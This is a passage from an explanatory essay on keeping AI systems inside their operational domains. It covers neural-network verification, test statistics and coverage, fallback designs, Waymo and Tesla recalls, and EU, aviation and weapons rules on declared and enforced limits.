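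One way around the problem is to put a second network in front that draws the picture from a few physical numbers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes such a problem set for an aircraft taxiing along a taxiway. The four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. The verifier can then work with ranges of real positions, and in 2026 nine tools settled all 60 problems, proving 59 of them. However, the proofs apply to pictures that the drawing network produces and may not carry over to camera images, just as the X-Plane detector's good results did not carry over to other imagery.

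Verifying text classifiers poses a similar difficulty. One set of problems uses a small classifier whose input is a sentence encoded as 30 numbers. For each sentence, the researchers generated variations with the same meaning and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The best tools refuted 662 of the 1,080 properties, but a counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence.

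Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this makes it less accurate. One image classifier in the competition that was trained this way classified 84% of its test pictures correctly. For 66% of the pictures, the verifier proved that the classifier's correct answer would stay the same if each pixel changed by up to 2 parts in 255. A version trained to tolerate changes of up to 8 parts in 255 classified only 57% of the pictures correctly, and the verifier proved its correct answers stable for 35%.

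### Errors in the proofs themselves

Verifiers have bugs. Ladner and colleagues count a result as incorrect if a tool gives the wrong answer or fails to supply a valid counterexample. On the main problem sets, α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result and NeuralSAT, another strong tool, had 94. Vibecheck, which placed second, had none. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

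A wrong proof can also go unnoticed, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and rely on another tool to find a counterexample. On the vision transformer problems, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while no other tool reported more than 123. This may be a real advance, but Kaulen and colleagues note that the designers had already removed most problems with counterexamples, so this set may not expose a faulty verifier. ACT also had ten incorrect results on other sets. A longer-term aim of the competition is to require proofs that a separate program can check.

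Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers round them, and even adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the result. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing techniques therefore can't certify that the software is free of faults. These small differences matter only when an output lies very close to the limit, so engineers can reduce the risk by proving a stricter property than they need.

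### What a clean test record can show

Where proof is out of reach, engineers can test the system on inputs drawn at random from the domain. If it fails with probability p each time, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1 in 1,000 and n is 3,000, this comes to just under 5%. So if a system passes 3,000 trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, engineers would need about three million trials without a failure, and more if the system failed even once.

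The trials also have to be independent. If the runway detector had got all 2,212 test pictures right, the rule would put its failure rate below about 0.14%. But the pictures show only 79 runways, and if a runway is hard to detect, the detector may well get most pictures of it wrong. If success depended entirely on the runway, there would be only 79 independent trials, and the limit would be 3.7%.

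Even a valid limit on the failure rate is an average, and it applies only to the population from which the trials came. Suppose a driverless car always does the wrong thing at a stopped school bus, and one in every 10,000 situations it meets involves one. A set of 3,000 random trials would have a 74% chance of including no stopped school bus. The car could then pass every trial and be correctly judged to fail less than once in 1,000 situations, but still fail at every stopped school bus.

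### Checking that tests reach the whole domain

One remedy is to test every part of the domain. To measure coverage, engineers can divide each parameter's range into bins and count how many combinations of bins, or cells, contain at least one test. The runway detector's domain has six parameters, so ten bins for each give a million cells, and the 7,868 pictures inside the domain can reach at most 0.8% of them. Even these bins are coarse, since each distance bin is about 540 metres long. Treating each of the 27 runways separately would reduce that maximum to 0.03%.

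Engineers can set a lower target by requiring only that every pair of bins from different parameters occur together in some test. There are 1,500 such pairs, and 7,868 well-chosen pictures could easily include them all. These tests would reveal an error that depends on two conditions, such as a steep approach combined with a tilted wing, but could miss one that depends on three.

Guidance from Europe's aviation safety agency asks for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set" but doesn't explain how to demonstrate it. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a method in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. Engineers first merge parameters that describe similar conditions, then work out how the remaining ones depend on each other. They use those relationships to remove combinations that are impossible or harmless, divide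 the rest into bins, and list every bin that has no test.

The researchers, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), tried this on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. The system's five parameters gave 55,296,000 cells. The researchers cut these to 192,000 by ignoring the previous advice and assuming that the other aircraft flies level.

Physics then removed more. An aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, and the researchers count a vertical gap of 100 feet or less as a near collision. With t seconds left until the aircraft are closest, a conflict is therefore possible only if the present gap in feet is at most

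100 + 53.3 × t.

With ten seconds left, this is about 633 feet. The method drops every cell with a larger gap and every cell in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, which leaves 76,416 cells.

The researchers had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. They covered 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.4%), but only 2,001 of the 76,416 that mattered (2.6%). The method had discarded more than two-thirds of the cells with data as harmless or out of reach. Without it, the researchers might have thought that almost two million rows were enough. Stefani and colleagues point out that the earlier simulations were not designed for coverage, and the list of the 74,415 cells that mattered but had no data shows which simulations to run next.

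Most of the reduction came from the two simplifications, though, not from physics. If the other aircraft can climb or descend, the cells that the second simplification removed have to be included again. Stefani and colleagues consider their exclusions conservative, but the one for aircraft moving apart is questionable, because a network that wrongly told a descending pilot to climb could create a conflict in a cell that nobody had to test.

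A cell also counts as covered as soon as it contains one test, whether or not the network gave the right advice. For this reason, the researchers describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient. Rabe's *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* proposes also setting a minimum amount of data for each scenario. That helps, but the amount of data needed grows quickly. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 in each of the 76,416 cells would take about 229 million trials without a failure.

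With so few parameters, proof may be the better choice. Each cell is a small box of inputs, so a verifier could check the whole cell at once. At two seconds per cell, about the pace of the ACAS Xu proofs, checking every cell would take 42 hours. Someone would first have to state which advice is acceptable in each cell. This option doesn't exist for the runway detector, because its cells are boxes of positions while its inputs are images.

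### School buses in clear daylight

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In December 2025, the driverless taxi company Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles because some had stopped for such a bus and then driven on too early. Waymo described the problem to NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

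The cause was a conflict between two sensible aims, waiting for a school bus and staying out of its way. Waymo had designed its cars to keep clear of priority vehicles, including school buses, so the software in a waiting car could conclude that the car was blocking one and should move. This feature had existed for some time without causing the problem. Then a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do, and the cars began to conclude wrongly that they should move.

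Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September and knew of 12 traffic citations by mid-November, but no collisions. It installed a fix in all the vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The filing doesn't give the number of school buses that the cars encountered, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. The case does show that a test record applies only to one version of the software, so the new release needed its own evidence, however many school buses the cars had handled correctly before August.

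Problems continued after the correction. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating several incidents in Austin, Texas. Its preliminary report from March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils. The software then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

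This second failure was partly due to human error, and five other vehicles passed the same bus. But the software had referred the decision to a person, who got it wrong, and the car acted on that person's answer. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause.

Nothing in either account suggests that the system had left its domain. In Austin it was daylight, the weather was clear, the road was dry and the speed limit was 35 miles per hour. School buses are common on weekday mornings, so checking the written conditions or comparing the scene with the training data would probably not have raised an alarm. The correct behaviour was easy to specify because state law already required it.

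## What the system does when it leaves the domain

Proofs and test records cover the system's behaviour inside the domain. Once the system leaves it, safety depends on the fallback, which the fourth premise requires to be safe in itself. Designers mostly choose from four kinds of fallback: handing control to a person, making a minimal-risk manoeuvre such as pulling over, switching to a simpler controller, and abstaining, which means giving no answer. Each is safe only under certain conditions, so a fallback has a domain too, and a storm may take a car outside both domains at once.

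### Handing over to a person

A handover is safe if the person has enough warning, is fit to take over and can tell what has gone wrong. UN Regulation No. 157 sets a minimum warning time for cars that keep their lane on motorways while the driver does something else. When such a car needs the driver to take over, it issues a request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it starts to bring itself to a stop, unless it has a severe fault. It must also check throughout that the driver is in the seat, belted and showing signs of being awake.

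The car keeps driving during those ten seconds. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, it covers 361 metres. It is then designed to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, stopping takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. The car therefore takes 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre to stop after the request.

This is manageable if the car can foresee leaving its domain. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the regulation requires the car to make the request early enough that it can stop before it gets there. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or bad weather, the car has to make the request as soon as it detects the problem. A car that detects roadworks 200 metres ahead at 130 km/h will reach them in under six seconds, when the driver may still be putting down a phone. Unless the car brakes early, the automated system has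 to drive through conditions its designers meant to leave to a person.

A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so it requests help from remote staff. They can give a wrong answer even when the car has already stopped, as happened with the school bus in Austin. A storm can also take every car in a city out of its domain within the same hour, and a company with enough remote staff for an ordinary day may then have too few.

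### Stopping

A minimal-risk manoeuvre aims to bring the car to what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. This is safe only if the car can reach the stopping place and that place is safer than the road ahead. The UN regulation's basic manoeuvre is to slow down in the lane with the hazard lights on. This is safer than driving on with nobody in control, but it can leave a stationary car on a motorway.

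Stopping is also more disruptive when many cars do it at once, because they can block ambulances as well as other traffic. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) mentions a malfunction in April 2026 that left more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan.

Pulling over can itself take a car into danger. The Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) reports that its videographer Rachael Knudsen was riding in a Waymo taxi during a storm on 20 May 2026 when the car tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park. A remote agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for five to ten minutes and then got out by itself. It got stuck a third time under a bridge, where by Knudsen's account it had taken the lane with more water. The first incident is the most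 relevant of the three because the fallback needed a dry place to stop and the car park was flooded.

### Switching to a simpler controller

Engineers can also pair a learned controller with a simple one that they have verified. The learned controller normally runs the machine. A monitor continually checks whether the simple controller could keep the machine safe if it took over now, and switches to it just before that stops being true. Control engineers call this a Simplex architecture. The advantage is that nobody has to verify the learned controller. But the monitor and the simple controller have to be correct, and the simple controller has to work in the conditions that caused the switch.

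Suppose the simple controller only brakes. A car travelling at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes bite and a deceleration b, needs a distance of

d = v × t + v² / 2b

to stop. At 40 mph (17.9 metres per second), with half a second's delay and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, that comes to 49 metres. If the monitor switches when an obstacle is 49 metres away, the car just stops in time. On packed snow, the tyres might manage only 2 metres per second squared. The car would then need 89 metres, and a switch at 49 metres would have it reach the obstacle at about 28 mph. The proof that the controller stops in time was correct for a dry road, but snow is also one of the likelier reasons for the car to leave its domain.

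Fraunhofer has studied a milder version of this problem, in which one car is following another on a motorway when it starts to rain. The gap was safe for the dry domain but may be too short for the wet one, in which case the car briefly violates its safety target even though it made no error. The car can drop back, but that takes time, so Fraunhofer derives two thresholds, one for the braking capacity the car must have in case the vehicle ahead brakes hard, and one for how long it may take to become safe again. These thresholds determine whether the car can keep driving or must perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

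### A chatbot that refuses and an aircraft that can't stop

Abstention is the simplest fallback for a system that only gives answers. If a booking assistant declines a question about tax law, the passenger is no worse off than before and can ask someone else. Abstention works only if nothing gets worse while the question goes unanswered and the user has somewhere else to turn. Both conditions usually hold for a chatbot, but they may not if the user is describing the symptoms of an overdose. Referring that user to the emergency services is a better fallback than only refusing to answer.

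The runway detector can abstain by drawing no box, but the aircraft keeps moving, so somebody has to find the runway or break off the landing. This is harder the closer the aircraft is to the runway. At a typical airliner's approach speed of about 140 knots, an aircraft at the far edge of the detector's domain, three nautical miles out, is 77 seconds from the aiming point. At the near edge, 148 metres out, it is two seconds away and no more than ten metres up. Abstention is a reasonable fallback at the far edge, but at the near edge it is safe only if the pilot was already looking at the runway and flying the aircraft.

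Breaking off an approach is also a flying task that places demands on fuel, engines and airspace, and an aircraft can't repeat it indefinitely. Dario and colleagues' monitors rejected about two pictures in five. If every rejection at that rate ended the approach, few aircraft would be able to land.

A language model that acts through tools can't always stop safely partway through a task, which makes it more like the aircraft than the chatbot. If an agent stops after deleting a customer's old records but before writing the new ones, it leaves things worse than if it had never started. To let it abstain safely, its designers have to make every step reversible or have it check that it is still within its domain before the first irreversible step.

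### Flood water that the car detected

Two Waymo recalls in 2026 show the fourth premise failing on public roads, in different ways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) gives the company's account of the first. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept the car into a creek in San Antonio, Texas, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Nobody was hurt.

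Slowing down protects a car much less from deep water than from many other hazards. A slower car can stop sooner and hits things less hard, but deep water will still float it. Waymo left the cause blank in its filing, but The Next Web attributes the accident to software that had no hard-stop condition for water in the car's path.

The condition for stopping isn't simple to write, since most wet roads are passable and stopping on a 40 mph road carries its own risk. The designers have to decide how much doubt should make the car stop. If driving into impassable water is 100 times as bad as stopping for a puddle, the car should stop whenever the chance that the water is impassable exceeds about 1%. If it stops only when that chance is high, it will drive into some floods.

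The San Antonio car may not have left its domain as written. Waymo didn't exclude the conditions that make such floods likely until after the event, so the specification may have been flawed as well as the car's response. Either way, the car's computer already had the information needed to stop.

### Construction zones that the cars drove into

The other recall concerns 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway travel. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reviewed one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which its cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve awareness of closures.

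On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo blames the software for "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both, but doesn't say which cause applied to each car. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day.

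In the Phoenix events, the cars failed to detect that they had left their domain, assuming that no sensible domain includes a closed ramp. No fallback could have helped, because nothing triggered one. In San Antonio, the system detected the water but responded badly, so a better water sensor would have made no difference. At least some of the Bay Area cars may have had a mixture of the two problems, in which the software had evidence of the cones but gave more weight to something else.

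Engineers can easily put too much effort into detecting exits from the domain and too little into the fallback. The share of exits a system handles safely is the share its monitor detects multiplied by the share of those in which the fallback works. If the monitor detects 95% of exits and the fallback works in 90% of those, the system handles 85.5% safely. A perfect monitor would raise that only to 90%. Research on detection has a large literature and standard scores, but it doesn't improve the fallback.

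Waymo's software update addressed both. It improved the recognition of construction zones and ranked them higher against other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detects that it *may* be in such a zone, which is a response designed for doubt. In addition, Waymo improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more scope to help a car that had entered one. It began installing the update on 16 June, began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. (Riders may have waited longer, since NewsRadio WFLA's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) reported the return of freeway service only on 30 July.)

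### Narrowing the domain as a remedy

In both recalls, Waymo narrowed the domain before it repaired anything. After the San Antonio flood, it used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude further conditions that raise the risk of meeting a flooded higher-speed road. All 3,791 affected vehicles had this interim remedy on the day of the accident.

A fleet owner can move that fast because it decides where every car goes. It has no customers to notify and no workshop appointments to arrange. It can also stop sending cars to a place within minutes, without understanding the fault, whereas repairing the software means finding the cause, changing a learned system and collecting new evidence.

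Narrowing the domain also preserves most of the existing test evidence. If a system fails at a rate p across its whole domain and keeps a share s of its operation, the failure rate in the remaining part is at most p/s. A fleet that fails on one trip in 10,000 and drops a fifth of its trips will fail on at most one in 8,000 of the rest, even if none of the dropped trips had failed. Normally the fleet drops its riskiest trips, so the rate falls. No such bound exists for widening a domain, because the old tests included none of the new conditions.

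A narrower domain is difficult to specify when the operator can't directly check the condition it excludes. Waymo wants to exclude flooded roads, but a dispatcher can't look up which roads are currently under water, so the company uses proxies such as weather alerts and maps of flood-prone places. By the criteria for a signature, an official flood warning is measurable, sharply bounded and independent of the car. However, it is only loosely related to the danger, because it covers a whole region and the danger is a dip in a particular road.

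Two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area on the day of the San Antonio accident, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. If they were issued before the car reached the water, a rule based on warnings would have kept it away. The same kind of rule failed a month later in Atlanta, in the storm that caught Knudsen. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that an empty Waymo car got stuck in flood water before the National Weather Service had issued any warning, watch or advisory, and before the company's other triggers took effect. Waymo told AJC that such alerts are only one of its inputs, but didn't answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main.

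A company can set its proxies more cautiously, but this causes false alarms. Waymo stopped its service in Texas that week because of the forecast alone, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026). With San Antonio already closed, this left five cities without the service, though most of their streets were presumably dry for most of that time. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, told TTNews that pausing was right in the short term, but that a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather because everyone else does.

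Taking precautions didn't fully solve the problem either. Waymo tracked a storm and reduced its fleet before heavy rain hit the Bay Area on 18 November, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded junction in San Francisco and another broke down elsewhere, and the company suspended the service at about 11 a.m. Waymo was still developing the final remedy for the flood recall when it filed its report in May, and it doesn't appear to have announced one since.

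Excluding freeways is a much better restriction than excluding likely floods. A car can check on its map whether a road is a freeway. Staying off freeways is a crude restriction, since it rules out many miles with no construction, but it keeps the car out of every freeway construction zone. A restriction based on rain forecasts can miss floods, because water can collect on a street that no forecast mentioned.

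The weakness of the freeway restriction appeared when Waymo lifted it. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight further incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. There were no collisions or injuries. Waymo recalled all 4,488 vehicles in its fleet and took them off freeways again. Without the number of freeway miles before and after June, nobody outside the company can tell whether the update had made such incidents rarer, but it clearly hadn't ended them. (NHTSA is now asking much the same about the school-bus update, since most of the violations it knows of came after the fix.)

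This time Waymo can't decide alone when to return to freeways. California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted the company's permit on 11 November, after three cars entered a closure on Route 101 and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The department has set no date for the cars' return. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that it first wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

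## Who keeps the system inside its domain

Waymo can take its cars off freeways overnight because it operates all of them. Most makers instead sell their systems to customers, who decide where to use them. The fifth premise, that the restriction stays in force, then depends on customers who never saw the test evidence.

A maker can declare a system's domain by stating it in a manual or contract and expecting users to comply, or enforce it by building in a limit so that the system won't start outside the domain. For example, a drone maker might ask owners in a leaflet to stay away from airports, or install software that keeps the motors off near them. To enforce a domain, the machine must be able to check some measurable sign that it is inside. A maker can declare any condition, even one that nobody could measure, but the declaration works only as far as users obey it.

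### Autopilot at Williston and Delray Beach

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S struck a truck turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, and the car's driver died. The driver was using Autopilot, which combines cruise control with automatic steering and requires the driver to watch the road throughout. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) explains that neither Autopilot nor the emergency brakes responded to the truck, because Tesla hadn't designed them to detect crossing traffic.

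In the owner's manual, Tesla restricted automatic steering to highways "where access is limited by entry and exit ramps". Traffic doesn't normally cross such roads. US Highway 27A, where the crash happened, has side roads and gaps in its median, so it was outside the declared domain.

The investigators distinguish "hard" constraints, which the car enforces, from "soft" ones, which the driver reads about but the car doesn't enforce. The seat belt was a hard constraint, since Autopilot wouldn't start until the driver had fastened it. The type of road was only a soft constraint. The car also checked for hands on the steering wheel, but leniently. Autopilot was active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and the car detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

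Tesla could have enforced the manual's limits on where to use Autopilot. Road type is a good signal here because it is closely tied to the danger of crossing traffic. Tesla's software already classified roads from commercial map data and adjusted the maximum cruising speed to match. But its categories didn't match the manual's. It classed US-27A as a "preferred" road, apparently because a strip of earth divides the two directions of traffic, and would have let the driver set a speed of up to 90 mph. So if Tesla had blocked Autopilot on all other roads, the car would still have been steering itself when it reached the truck.

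The NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and that the regulator, NHTSA, find a way to verify this. Tesla had by then updated its software so that drivers who ignored repeated warnings lost automatic steering for an hour or until they restarted the car, and the type of road affected how soon the warnings came. But drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

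On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove at 69 mph into the side of a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. As in the Williston crash, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's overreliance on automation. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* also lists as contributing causes Tesla's failure to limit where the system could run and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check such limits.

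PBS points out that the NTSB can only make recommendations. By October 2021, the other five carmakers had described what they would do, but Tesla had not officially responded, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*. At a 2020 hearing reported by KQED, the NTSB's director of highway safety called NHTSA's hands-off approach "misguided".

### The driver as the safeguard

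Tesla says that Autopilot assists drivers, who should always pay attention and be ready to act. After the Williston findings, the company replied that Autopilot significantly increases safety (Fortune, 2017). On this view, the driver keeps the system inside its domain, and a driver who is watching can brake for a truck that the car doesn't detect. NHTSA initially reasoned similarly. Its first investigation ended in 2017 without identifying a defect, and the agency noted that Autopilot needs the driver's full and continual attention.

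One objection to relying on drivers is that a system that steers well for half an hour gives them little reason to keep watching. The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 59 of 109 Autopilot crashes with enough data, the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver for at least five seconds before impact. Among 135 incidents with a record of the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked in the last second or not at all. These figures show that drivers were often inattentive before crashes, but not how often Autopilot drivers in general stop paying attention.

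The driver can also override a limit that the car enforces. In July 2026, the NTSB found that a Tesla driver in Texas had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down before the car hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Restricting where Autopilot can run wouldn't have stopped the car.

### The December 2023 recall and its aftermath

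NHTSA's second investigation, reported in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), reached a different conclusion from its first. It covered 956 crashes, of which the agency treated 467 as relevant. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. In another 111, the driver had inadvertently switched off the automatic steering. In the remaining 145, the car left the road in low-grip conditions, such as wet weather, and NHTSA describes using the system in these conditions as outside Tesla's recommendations. The agency found that foreseeable misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

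Enforcing the declared road type wouldn't have prevented all of these crashes. Even on a freeway, which is inside the domain, a car can come upon a parked fire engine or a driver can nudge the wheel by mistake. The totals don't show how many of the 211 frontal crashes happened on roads with crossing traffic, although one fatal crash, at Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, closely resembled Williston. The data also can't give a reliable crash rate, because Tesla's cars mostly report only crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police record.

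In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 American cars with Autopilot, accepting that its controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that, as quoted by Teslarati, covered use "outside controlled access highways" and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update made misuse harder but didn't confine Autopilot to the roads specified in the manual.

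NHTSA opened a new inquiry in April 2024, on the day it closed the old one. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it. A limit the user can switch off is closer to a declared domain than an enforced one. By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), so a maker could impose a real restriction quickly if it chose to. The agency doesn't appear to have published a conclusion on whether the remedy works.

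Some conditions are harder to enforce than road type. Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, relies on cameras, and glare, dust or fog can blind them. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) stepped up an investigation into crashes in which the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates*.

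Outsiders also need records to find out whether a limit held. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that two Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stopped in live traffic lanes when the crashes happened, and that Tesla had redacted the reasons from its filings. Without those reasons, the public can't tell whether the cars stopped because they detected that they had left their domain or because of a fault.

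### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

European law also starts from a declared domain. Under the EU's AI Act (2024), a system's "intended purpose" is the use for which its provider intends it, including the context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions and technical documents define that purpose, but so do its advertisements and sales statements. A company therefore can't confine a product to motorways in the manual while advertising it for every road. (NHTSA made a related complaint about the name "Autopilot", which it thought invited drivers to trust the system too much.)

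Besides declaring an intended purpose, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help select job applicants, to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as those of proper use. The term means use outside the intended purpose that may result from human behaviour, or interaction with other systems, that one could reasonably expect. Providers must first remove or reduce the risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and then address what remains through safeguards, information and training. A provider would find it hard to defend relying only on a warning in the manual if a simple technical check could keep the system inside its domain.

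Organisations that use high-risk systems have other duties, and must follow the instructions. An organisation that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

The Act came into force in August 2024 and originally set August 2026 as the start of these obligations for most high-risk systems, and August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Under that timetable, regulators have not yet enforced the obligations, so it is unclear how strictly they will read "foreseeable".

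### European aviation rules

The Act applies to some products, including aircraft, only indirectly, through changes to aviation law. The aviation agency EASA is writing the detailed requirements. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain". It suggests that authorities ask applicants what the system should not be used for and how they will detect misuse after it enters service. It also warns that having a person "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

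An aviation declaration is worded much like Tesla's manual, but a regulator approves its limits before anyone flies, and an airline that ignores them risks losing its permission to operate. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for the new rules, lists regulations on airworthiness, airline operations, crew licences, air traffic control and drones that the agency intends to amend. One limit on a landing aid could then bind the company that designs it, the airline that buys it and the pilot who uses it. The limit is not technically enforced, so the pilot may still be able to switch the aid on in fog, but several organisations have reasons to prevent that.

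Most of EASA's rules for AI in aviation are still in draft. Its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, offers objectives that applicants can use until binding rules exist. The first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, was published on 10 November 2025 and sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA's September paper doesn't list the second proposal among recent publications.

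In June 2026 the agency also released a third version of its guidance, open for comment until 12 August. It covers advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or "not present during the operation" (EASA, 2026). With no pilot on board to obey declared limits, designers will have to rely much more on enforced limits.

### Limits on what, where and how long a weapon may attack

The AI Act excludes systems made solely for military purposes. In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a treaty banning those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict and those that select and attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, limiting the area, duration and scale of use, and keeping the weapons away from places where civilians are present. People would also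 have to be able to supervise a weapon and switch it off.

Limits on area and duration are much easier to enforce than limits on targets, because they require only a position reading and a clock. They also reduce the harm from a bad target signature. Suppose, for illustration, that a drone searches a strip one kilometre wide at 100 kilometres per hour, over country with 20 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target. In half an hour it examines about 1,000 vehicles and can be expected to pick one wrongly. In six hours it examines about 12,000 and can be expected to pick 12 wrongly. A shorter time limit reduces the expected mistakes in proportion, even though the drone is no better at recognising targets. It also leaves less time for a bus to arrive in an area that was empty when the commander approved the attack.

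States have not yet agreed to negotiate such rules. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), works by consensus. Midway through its November 2026 review conference in Geneva, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final text. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the failure to agree on negotiations to American and Russian opposition.

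The conference instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose content and legal status remain open. For now, each armed force decides how to apply the existing laws of war to the domain of its own weapons. Even with a treaty, compliance would be hard to verify, because two drones that look identical to an inspector from outside can have different time limits in their software.

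### Pressure to widen the domain

Every restriction rules out some uses of the system, so people who want those uses have a reason to loosen the restriction. For a company, that reason is revenue. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began a commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, and told the regulator that it plans to add vehicles and locations, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). NHTSA opened an audit the same day into how Tesla had certified the cars. Because the Cybercab has no driver, Tesla has to enforce the car's domain itself, but it also earns more with each place it adds. Competition adds pressure to expand quickly, since a rival that opens in a city first may keep the customers.

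Armed forces face particularly strong pressure to relax a system's limits. If a weapon won't attack inside towns, an enemy who learns of the limit can place its launchers there. If jamming cuts the link to the operator, a commander may want the weapon to continue without the operator. These pressures are strongest during a war, when there is the least time for testing.

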